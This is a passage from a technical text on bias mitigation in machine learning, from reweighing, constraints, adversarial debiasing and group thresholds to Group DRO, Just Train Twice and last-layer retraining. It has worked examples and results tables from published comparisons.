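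Resampling serves the same purpose for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. The developer draws records until each of the four groups has its weighted count, so the 30 positive women become 75 rows, many of them duplicates, and 45 of the negative women are dropped. Uniform sampling picks the rows to duplicate or drop at random. Preferential sampling picks those closest to the border between the two labels, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. A more intrusive method, massaging, changes labels. In this example it would relabel the 45 most promising negative women as positive and the 45 least promising positive men as negative, which also makes 25% of each sex positive. Kamiran and Calders got the best results from massaging and preferential sampling, with little loss of accuracy, but they tested simple models such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour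 classifiers.

Reweighing the training data to equalize approval rates does not guarantee that the network will approve men and women at equal rates. A network that classified every record correctly would have equal approval rates on the weighted data, but it would still approve 10% of women and 31% of men among real applicants. The record weights only influence which errors the network makes, so they have little effect on a large network that fits nearly all its training records. A developer who reweighs therefore still has to measure the gap in approval rates on held-out data.

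Pre-processing is popular, probably because it works with any kind of model. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found it in 37.9% of the GitHub projects it examined, compared with 17.2% for post-processing. However, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* that pre-processing has received less research attention than the other two approaches and lacks standard evaluation tools.

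### Penalties and constraints

Since the ordinary training loss has no term for fairness, a developer can add one. For demographic parity, a simple version is

L(θ) + λ · (m_A − m_B)²

where m_A and m_B are the network's average output probabilities for groups A and B, and λ sets how much a gap costs relative to prediction errors. For equalized odds, the developer computes the averages separately for people with positive and negative labels. The penalty uses probabilities because approval counts change in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction to follow.

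This substitution can hide a gap in approval rates. If everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, both averages are 0.6 and the penalty is zero. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network approves all of group A and only half of group B. The developer also can't tell in advance which λ will produce an acceptable gap, so they have to train with several values.

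A constraint lets the developer state the permitted gap directly. The best-known method of this kind comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues. It minimises the error rate subject to limits on the gaps, and it does so by training ordinary classifiers repeatedly with changing costs. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes the main version, called exponentiated gradient. In outline:

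1. The program gives each fairness constraint a weight.
2. It trains a classifier on data in which each decision has a cost, made up of the cost of an error plus or minus an amount that depends on the person's group and the constraint weights.
3. It measures how far the classifier violates each constraint and raises the weights exponentially with the violation, so the most violated constraint gains the most.
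4. It repeats the last two steps many times, and the final decision rule picks at random among the trained classifiers.

Suppose that 70% of applicants are men, each error has a cost of 1, and the constraint, with weight 0.2, limits how far men's approval rate may exceed the overall rate. Approving a man then adds 0.2 × (1/0.7 − 1) = 0.086 to the total cost, and approving a woman subtracts 0.2. If a man has probability p of repaying, approving him has an expected cost of (1 − p) + 0.086 and refusing him has an expected cost of p, so approving him has the lower cost when p is above 54%. For a woman, the threshold is 40%. A classifier that has access to sex and predicts well will therefore learn a separate threshold for each sex without anyone setting it explicitly.

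*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, warns that the difference between two groups can reach twice the bound that the developer enters. This can happen because the method compares each group with the whole population, and two groups can lie on opposite sides of the overall rate.

The random choice among classifiers is also a drawback because two identical applicants can receive different decisions, which is hard to justify to the one who is rejected. It also complicates the flip test. A tester who runs each version of a record only once will find differences due to chance, so the tester must compare approval probabilities instead. *FIFA* (2022) notes that a variant called grid search avoids the randomness by returning a single deterministic classifier.

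### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor does the task, and the adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, the output carries information about the attribute, and training adjusts the predictor to remove that information.

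The fairness criterion depends on the adversary's inputs and training data. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the model's output. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so it can improve only if the output contains information about sex that the label does not. For equal opportunity, it receives only the output but trains only on people with a positive label. The output is always a probability, because a hard decision would have no useful gradient.

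Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's. At each step, the adversary's weights move to lower L_A. The predictor's weights θ move in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

where both gradients are with respect to θ, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that points along ∇L_A. The first term makes predictions more accurate. The last makes the adversary's task harder, and α sets its strength. The middle term prevents the first from undoing the last.

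For example, suppose a predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the middle term, the expression is (2, 4), so the weights move in the direction (−2, −4). This lowers both losses, and a lower adversary loss means the output reveals more about sex. The projection of (3, 4) onto (1, 0) is (3, 0). Subtracting it changes the expression to (−1, 4), so the weights move in the direction (1, −4), which still lowers the predictor's loss but raises the adversary's.

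Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell tested the method on Adult, with equalized odds for men and women as the goal. Their predictor was a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network without hidden layers. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates, in per cent, changed as follows:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
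| False negative rate | 44.9 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |

Both gaps nearly vanished, and neither remaining difference is statistically significant. However, the test set contained only 590 high-earning women, so the gap in false negative rates is uncertain by about 4.4 percentage points either way. The false negative rates converged mainly because the new model did worse on men. It missed 222 more high-earning men than the old model and correctly identified only two more high-earning women.

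#### Unstable training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell call training two models against each other "often touchy" and report that bad settings quickly make it diverge. Their first models on the Adult dataset often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They fixed this by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. They also prove that the method achieves the chosen criterion if both models converge and the adversary's loss meets certain conditions, but they admit that most neural networks don't meet the conditions on the loss.

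A developer can deal with this instability by training several times from different random weights and measuring each result on validation data. A failed run usually shows up as a large gap or poor accuracy, so the instability mainly adds training time rather than hiding unfairness.

#### Information that another classifier can recover

A weak adversary can miss bias in the network's scores. Suppose every woman scores 0.5, while half the men score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The average score is the same for both sexes, so an adversary limited to linear relationships learns nothing about sex from the scores. But a classifier that checks whether a score is close to 0.5 can identify everyone's sex. With a cut-off of 0.6, the network approves half the men and no women. The proof rules this case out by assuming that the adversary predicts the attribute from the output as well as any classifier could.

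Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell do not report checking their finished model with a new classifier, but developers should. They can train several kinds of classifier on held-out records to predict a protected attribute such as sex from the network's output, and see whether any does better than chance. Even if none does, the network's hidden layers may still encode the attribute, because the adversary receives only the output. This doesn't affect whether the decisions meet the group criterion, but it matters if another team reuses those layers for a different task.

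#### A conflict with the flip test

In one of their simulated examples, group criteria conflict with the flip test. The model has two inputs, a protected attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tends to be higher when r is 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Training with the adversary changed the score to 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r offsets the generally higher values of u when r is 1, which gives demographic parity. But it also gives different scores to two people with the same u and different r, and creates discriminatory pairs where those scores lead to different decisions.

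### Separate thresholds for each group

Post-processing does not change the trained network. Hardt and colleagues choose a separate decision threshold for each group. For equal opportunity, they pick a true positive rate, find the threshold that produces it in each group, repeat this for other rates, and keep the rate with the lowest expected loss.

Equalized odds is harder because a single cut-off determines two rates. As the cut-off falls, the true positive rate and the false positive rate both rise, tracing the ROC curve. Each group has its own curve, and the curves may not cross at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomisation. A group can have two cut-offs. Everyone above the upper one is approved, everyone below the lower one is refused, and a weighted coin toss decides for the people in between.

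The bank from the previous section could satisfy equalized odds by raising group B's false positive rate to match group A's. This is the cheapest solution if the bank has only the network's yes-or-no decisions and both kinds of error cost the same. The bank would approve 96% of the group B applicants whom the network approves, plus a random 16% of those it refuses, and group A would gain nothing. Hardt and colleagues show that, under equalized odds in general, the worst-served group limits how well the final rule can perform.

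They also prove that separate thresholds are close to the best possible solution if the scores are good. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

(lowest possible loss under equalized odds) + 2√2 · d

Here d measures how far the network's score is from the best score anyone could compute from the same inputs. It is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the two scores in the share of people above that cut-off, among people of the same group and outcome. If d is 0.01, the developer gives up at most 0.028 by training without regard to fairness and adjusting afterwards.

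The thresholds are set using a sample, so the gap can be larger for new people than for that sample. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives a procedure that keeps the gap below a chosen limit with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of the data.

Separate thresholds fail the flip test by design. If the cut-off is 54% for men and 40% for women, anyone who scores between the two gets a different decision when their recorded sex changes. A search for discriminatory pairs will find these people easily, but it can't show whether the developer meant to treat them differently.

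### What the large comparisons found

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used about 11,000 trained models to test many researchers' assumption that such a simple adjustment must be worse than building fairness into training. They found no support for it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still says that in-processing methods, which build fairness into training, give the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness because they optimise both at once.

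They used five prediction tasks from the US census's American Community Survey, such as predicting income and health insurance coverage, along with data from a survey of medical spending. The datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. For each task, they combined four kinds of model, including neural networks, with five pre-processing and in-processing methods wherever the two were compatible. Including the models without any of these methods, this gave 20 combinations, and they trained each one 50 times with different settings. They measured fairness by equalized odds, across four racial groups in the main experiments.

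Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had distorted earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers had often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better only because its model was better. They had also required exact equality between groups from post-processing while allowing other methods some inequality. To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt chose the group thresholds that maximised each fairness-trained model's accuracy, with no fairness constraint. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are. To correct the second, they wrote a version of post-processing that permits a gap of any chosen size between groups.

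They then took the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and set its group thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. On test data, this model matched or beat all 1,000 models for each task at every level of unfairness, within the margin of error. The best of the other methods were exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, a fair version of gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the plain model. The two pre-processing methods did poorly.

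This is less surprising given the earlier calculation, where a constraint during training led to separate thresholds anyway. The result is strong evidence for large tabular datasets when the decision-maker knows each person's group. It doesn't cover images or text, or the methods of reweighing and adversarial debiasing. In every census task, the most accurate model used gradient boosting. A developer who has to use a neural network can still set group thresholds, but the theoretical guarantee weakens as the scores get worse.

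In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) shows that adjusting decision thresholds can fail in practice. Narla used Fairlearn, a widely used software library, to set thresholds for demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The tests covered logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on eight prediction tasks, including reoffending, law school outcomes and loan defaults. When the initial gap between the highest and lowest group rates exceeded 20 percentage points, the thresholds narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. When the initial gap was below 5 points, they widened it in 3 of 4 cases, though the changes were small.

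Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these groups determined the reported gap. For logistic regression, the gap appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but among groups with at least 30 people it shrank from 38.5 to 18.7. With small groups excluded throughout, the thresholds helped in 13 of the 14 cases.

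The last failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had set its thresholds on the training data, which the forest had fitted perfectly, and the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When he set them on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Neural networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly, so their thresholds need to be set on separate data too.

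Few other comparisons are as broad. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), most methods that try to combine the two kinds of fairness have been tested on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided COMPAS, because of the data errors that Barenstein documented, and German Credit, because it has only 1,000 records, which date from the 1970s and don't reliably show the applicants' sex.

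### The cost in accuracy

Estimates of the accuracy lost to mitigation vary widely. In Narla's law school task, mitigation narrowed the gap by 96% or 97% for all three models, but the random forest lost 1.0 point of accuracy while gradient boosting lost 15.9. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to fairness, because part of the loss comes from a change of goal. Narla had Fairlearn maximise balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal importance, and compared the result with models that used an ordinary cut-off. On COMPAS and census income, the loss was at most 3.5 points.

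Some of Cruz and Hardt's fairness-trained models were even more accurate on test data than the plain gradient boosting models, possibly because they had used far more computation. The developer therefore has to measure whether fairness training lowers the accuracy of the network in question, and by how much.

Accuracy can also be misleading when the labels are biased. If past managers unfairly rejected some women, a model that approves those women will be less accurate on the historical records but make better decisions.

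### Levelling down

A more serious objection is that a method can make groups equal by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. Adversarial debiasing equalised the false negative rates on Adult in almost exactly this way. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that found the same pattern in image and language tasks.

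Their own experiments on tabular data gave a different picture. They ran eight mitigation methods on five datasets with four kinds of model, including a neural network with five hidden layers, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Across 256 combinations of method and task with a single protected attribute, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 55.5% and fell in 4.3%. The favoured group's rate fell in 50.8% and rose in 7.4%. One group gained and the other lost, which Chen, Li and colleagues call a zero-sum trade-off. The average rates for the three methods described above, in per cent, were:

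| | True positive rate, favoured group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group | False positive rate, favoured group | False positive rate, disadvantaged group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mitigation | 70.4 | 60.5 | 33.4 | 22.9 |
| Reweighing | 64.6 | 66.1 | 29.1 | 26.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.4 | 64.9 | 33.4 | 23.5 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 66.0 | 63.1 | 32.3 | 28.7 |

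A positive decision here is a favourable one, such as approving a loan. Reweighing did well for such a simple method, though it slightly overshot on average. Adversarial debiasing closed the gap in true positive rates but barely changed the gap in false positive rates. It was also the least dependable of the three methods, because it significantly lowered the disadvantaged group's share of favourable decisions in 4 of 32 tasks, which reweighing and post-processing never did.

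The difference between tabular data and images may come from overfitting. Large image models can satisfy a fairness constraint with almost no errors on the training data but fail to do so on new images, which hurts every group. In the tabular experiments, the models made errors on 9% of the training records, and the training and test results agreed. If this explanation is right, a very large network trained on a small table could also level down.

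The usual remedy is to require a minimum true positive rate for every group, say 60%, instead of equal rates. The adversarial model on Adult would have failed this test, with 55.4% for women and 56.5% for men, and lowering the men's rate could not have helped it pass. The reductions method can enforce such a minimum because it accepts any linear limit on the groups' rates. With thresholds, the developer lowers the cut-off only for a group below the minimum. This also produces more false positives in that group, and a high minimum may be out of reach without better data. A related approach trains the model to maximize accuracy for whichever group has the lowest. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, reports that on Adult this raised the worst group's accuracy from 71.2% to 78.9%, while average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.1%.

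Chen, Li and colleagues tried something similar to a floor. They applied MirrorFair, the strongest of their eight methods, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, this significantly raised the favoured group's approval rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the disadvantaged group's rate almost unchanged. Overall accuracy stayed about the same in 28 tasks. But the gap in approval rates was wider in 16 tasks, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the version that left more people better off.

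Equal rates across groups can also hide a change that affects every group. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, Narla's gradient boosting model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate in every income group from under 4% to about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The switch to balanced accuracy probably explains much of the increase, but the ratio alone would make the result look like a success.

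### When the protected attribute is unavailable at decision time

To use separate thresholds, an organisation must know each person's group when it makes a decision. Often it doesn't have this information or isn't allowed to use it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age, so a lender would have trouble defending a higher cut-off for men. The remaining methods need group information only for a set of training and test records.

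Reweighing is the natural method to try first. It takes little computation, works with almost any training program, and did well in the comparison by Chen, Li and colleagues. Kamiran and Calders designed it for this situation, where the protected attribute is available during training but not when the model is used. However, it does not let the developer control the size of the final gap. If a regulator or client has set a limit, exponentiated gradient is a better choice, provided the organisation can train the model repeatedly and accept random decisions. Adversarial debiasing has an advantage when the protected attribute is continuous. For example, it can use age in years, whereas reweighing and thresholds would need age bands.

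Sometimes the developer can't retrain the network, perhaps because a vendor owns it. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) proposes training a second, smaller model that receives a person's ordinary inputs and the network's score, and reduces bias while changing as few decisions as possible. *CAFP* (2026) proposes a simpler method for networks that take the protected attribute as an input, which is to run the network once with each value of the attribute and average the two scores. Nobody needs to know the person's actual group. The averaged score passes every flip test on that attribute, because both versions of a record get the same average. The network can still use proxies for the attribute, so the gap between groups may remain.

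Any method that closes a group gap without using the attribute must rely on proxies for it. In the earlier calculation, the constraint set thresholds of 54% for men and 40% for women. A network that isn't given a person's sex can only use the probability q that someone with that record is a man, and approving the person adds 0.2 × (q/0.7 − 1) to the cost. A woman whose record is typical of women, with q = 0.1, faces a threshold of about 41%. If her occupation and working hours are more common among men, so that q = 0.9, her threshold is 53%, almost the same as a man's. Women as a group may still get the intended approval rate, but those whose careers are least typical of women benefit least.

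## Training a network not to rely on shortcut features

The methods in the previous section mostly change the rates at which a network approves people, without controlling which features it uses. Another line of research tries to stop networks from relying on shortcut features. Most of its experiments use photographs, where a developer can't remove a shortcut such as a person's sex by deleting a column of data.

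Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up the two standard tests in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the network has to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so a network can predict dark hair for almost every man and rarely be wrong.

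Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The worst groups are so small that their errors barely affect the average. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, so if the test images have the same mix, misclassifying 59% of blond men lowers average accuracy by only half a point.

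Each group here combines a label with an attribute, so accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men, and accuracy on dark-haired women is one minus the false positive rate for women. A method that raises worst-group accuracy therefore raises the minimum accuracy across both sexes and both labels, much like the remedy for levelling down that sets minimum rates.

### Why training settles for the easiest feature

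With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. An image with p = 0.99 therefore has one-fiftieth the influence of an image with p = 0.5.

Take 100 images of waterbirds, 95 on water and 5 on land. At the start, p is about 0.5 for all of them, so the 95 have a combined influence of 47.5. They push the network towards every feature they share, including the water and the bird's shape. Water covers much of the image and is easier to recognise, so the network learns it first. Once the water alone brings p to 0.99 for these 95 images, their combined influence is 0.95, so their push towards learning the bird's shape has fallen by 98%. The 5 images on land now have large gradients, but a big network can fit five images by memorising them. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained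 got at least 99.9% of the training images right in every group, including the groups they later did badly on in testing.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it with two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, one coordinate was enough to separate the classes, and the network ignored the other. Training for longer did not help, nor did a different optimiser, a different architecture or the usual kinds of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

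Networks seem to rely more strongly on simpler shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared several datasets in which the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 1.8% when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, and 38.2% when it was the sex of a person in a photograph. The tasks also differed, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference. In tabular data, a column value such as "husband" in the Adult dataset is about as simple as a shortcut can be.

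### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

max_g L_g(θ)

Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts it gradually. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) write out the update in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. In simplified form, each step of training does the following:

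1. It computes each group's loss on a small sample of records.
2. It multiplies each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.
3. It changes θ to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

The table shows two updates with invented losses and η = 0.5. In practice η is much smaller and the weights move more slowly.

| Group | Weight at start | First loss | Weight after first update | Second loss | Weight after second update |
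| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 25% | 0.1 | 16.7% | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 25% | 0.6 | 21.5% | 0.6 | 19.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 25% | 0.3 | 18.5% | 0.3 | 14.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25% | 2.0 | 43.3% | 1.2 | 53.3% |

For waterbirds on land, the first update gives 0.25 × exp(0.5 × 2.0) = 0.680. The products for the four groups add up to 1.570, so the new weight is 0.680/1.570 = 43.3%. The second update gives 0.433 × exp(0.5 × 1.2) = 0.789, and the total is 1.479, so the weight is now 53.3%. The weight keeps rising even though the group's loss has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2, because that loss is still the highest of the four. In ordinary training these images would have 1.2% of the weight.

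Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training data. Every group's loss then approaches zero, every factor exp(η × L_g) approaches 1, and the group weights stop changing. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ordinary training gave the same result. When they stopped training early, Group DRO reached 86.0% and 88.3%. Ordinary training with early stopping reached only 6.7% and 25.0%, so early stopping alone was not enough. A much stronger penalty on large network weights also worked for the images, but not for BERT, a language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

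Even with a strong penalty, small groups did worse on new images. Training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This adds C/7.5 for a group of 56 and C/60 for a group of 3,600, so the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose training loss is likely to understate their loss on new images.

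### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. For online comments, someone would have to read each one and note every religion, race or other identity that it mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's own mistakes instead:

1. The developer trains a first network for a limited number of steps and lists the training examples that it gets wrong.
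2. The developer trains a second network on a dataset that contains each of those examples λ times and every other example once.

Training of the first network has to stop early, or the network may memorise every training example and leave the list of mistakes empty. When training stops, the network has usually learned the shortcut, so its mistakes include many of the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose it misclassifies 200 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, including 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and λ is 50. The second dataset then has 4,595 + 200 × 50 = 14,595 rows, and the share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to 13.8%.

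The other 160 mistakes also appear 50 times each. Some of them may be wrongly labelled, since CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent. The developer also has to choose λ and the stopping point using worst-group accuracy on validation data, so that data still needs group labels. Across two image tasks and two text tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. Average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with ordinary training.

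### Deep feature reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, proposes a repair that takes less computation, deep feature reweighting (DFR). The developer trains the network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. The developer then retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group.

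For example, suppose b is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, s is +1 for the shape of a waterbird and −1 for that of a landbird, and the network classifies an image as a waterbird if 3b + s is positive. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network misclassifies it. The background doesn't predict the label in balanced data, so a new last layer trained on that data gives b a weight near zero. If the new score is 2s, the same bird scores +2 and is classified correctly.

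Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned the bird's shape, and gradient starvation suggests that it may not have. One likely reason it works anyway is that image networks in these experiments usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large, general photograph collection, and can already recognise the parts of animals. A network that starts from random weights, as tabular networks usually do, lacks this advantage. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that even image networks can lose a useful feature before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

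### How the methods compare

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, ran all three methods with the same kind of network, three times each. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA | Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 49.1 | 79.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small balanced set | 81.3 | 91.3 |
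| Group DRO | All training data and validation data | 88.0 | 88.8 |

All three methods helped greatly on CelebA, but on Waterbirds the gain from Just Train Twice was smaller than the variation between its runs. Deng and colleagues' result for ordinary training on Waterbirds is much higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found. This is probably partly because Deng and colleagues saved versions of each network during training and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. If so, some of the benefit of group labels comes from using them to choose which version to keep rather than to change the training.

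Reported scores often differ more between papers than between methods. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scores 73.8% in Mehta's comparison, 90.6% in the one by Jo and colleagues, and 78.6% in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, and after Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO scored 94.1%. A lead of two or three points on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

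Mehta's comparison is unusual because it includes the Adult dataset as well as images and text. Group DRO produced the rise from 71.2% to 78.9% on Adult mentioned in the previous section. Just Train Twice reached 77.4% and DFR 79.3%, with a similar drop in average accuracy. This suggests that the methods also work on tabular data, but the evidence is weak because the results come from ResNet-50, which was designed for images and is an odd choice for census records.

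Mehta also argues that unfairness, shortcuts and imbalanced groups are versions of one problem, and proposes measuring it by how much information a decision reveals about an attribute once the true label is known. This measure is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. According to the theory, worst-group accuracy should be similar on two datasets that are close on this measure. Mehta reports that it differed by 3.7 points between CelebA and Adult, close to the predicted 4.1. But the paper's results for ordinary training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the theory isn't a reliable way for developers to predict how a method will do on their own data.

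### Very small or changing minority groups

Delzer and Bender tested DFR and Group DRO with much less data. They used 800 training images and 200 validation images, of which each minority group had 8 and 2, respectively. On the CelebA hair task, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% before correction, 35.8% after DFR and 39.4% after Group DRO. The worst group had 165 test images, so DFR got four fewer right and Group DRO two more, differences well within chance variation. They did not test Just Train Twice.

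DFR failed because its balanced set had only 32 images, all from the original training data, and the network already classified every one correctly. The loss was close to zero, so there was almost no gradient to change the last layer. Images that the network had not seen would probably have helped, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work with the same data. They also applied Group DRO to a network that was already biased instead of training with it from the start, which probably made its results worse. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, while Group DRO raised it to 66.7%.

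The most consistent method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which creates the missing examples. A generator alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. This raised worst-group accuracy on the hair task from 40.6% to 67.9% when blond men were the only rare group. The comparison favours this method because its teacher was another network trained on balanced data, and the other methods had no access to such data. In practice, the teacher would be a person.

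A minority group can also be large enough but unrepresentative. Jo and colleagues trained networks on blond men without glasses and tested them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the usual split to 59.8%, and DFR's fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. Their method, which reached 72.1%, uses gradients to shift each example's internal features in the direction that raises the loss, with larger shifts for smaller groups, and trains the network to keep its predictions accurate despite these shifts. A model can lose its fairness at a new site when the people in a group there differ in this way from those in the training data.

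### What remains in the inner layers

A network can have good worst-group accuracy while its inner layers still encode the attribute. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CelebA with Group DRO and got a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They then froze the inner layers and trained a new last layer on the original, biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% that an ordinarily trained network got in the same test. A separate classifier could predict a person's sex from the inner layers with 92.5% accuracy.

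This doesn't show that the original last layer used sex to predict hair colour, because a layer can hold information that has no effect on the answer. As with adversarial debiasing, though, it matters if someone later reuses or updates the network. Deng and colleagues continued training their corrected networks in the ordinary way on the biased data, and after 30 passes through it most of the gains had disappeared:

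| Method | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 42.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.6% | 43.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 42.6% |

A routine update can therefore bring the shortcut back, and a team that updates a corrected network has to apply the correction again.

Some methods act on the inner layers directly. Deng and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the average inner features of men and women with the same hair colour. Combining this penalty with Group DRO raised the result with a new last layer from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered the accuracy of the classifier that predicts sex to 72.2%. After the 30 extra passes, however, worst-group accuracy was only 44.4%. Park and colleagues instead penalise the last layer for relying on differences between groups with the same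 label, and reward it for using differences between labels within a group. They report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Both methods need group labels for the training data.

### Choosing a method

If every training record has a group label, Group DRO with early stopping or a strong weight penalty is a good first choice. DFR is also worth trying because it takes little compute. In Delzer and Bender's tests, it usually needed only a few passes through its data, while Group DRO often needed several hundred. If the two do equally well, the developer can use DFR, which keeps the existing network and replaces only its last layer.

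With only a few hundred labelled records, the choice is between DFR and Just Train Twice. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, DFR did about as well as Just Train Twice on CelebA and ten points better on Waterbirds, so it is the better default if the labelled set contains enough minority-group examples. The follicle results suggest that about 100 per group can be enough, and 8 were clearly too few. Just Train Twice makes more sense if the network started from random weights and may never have learned the useful features.

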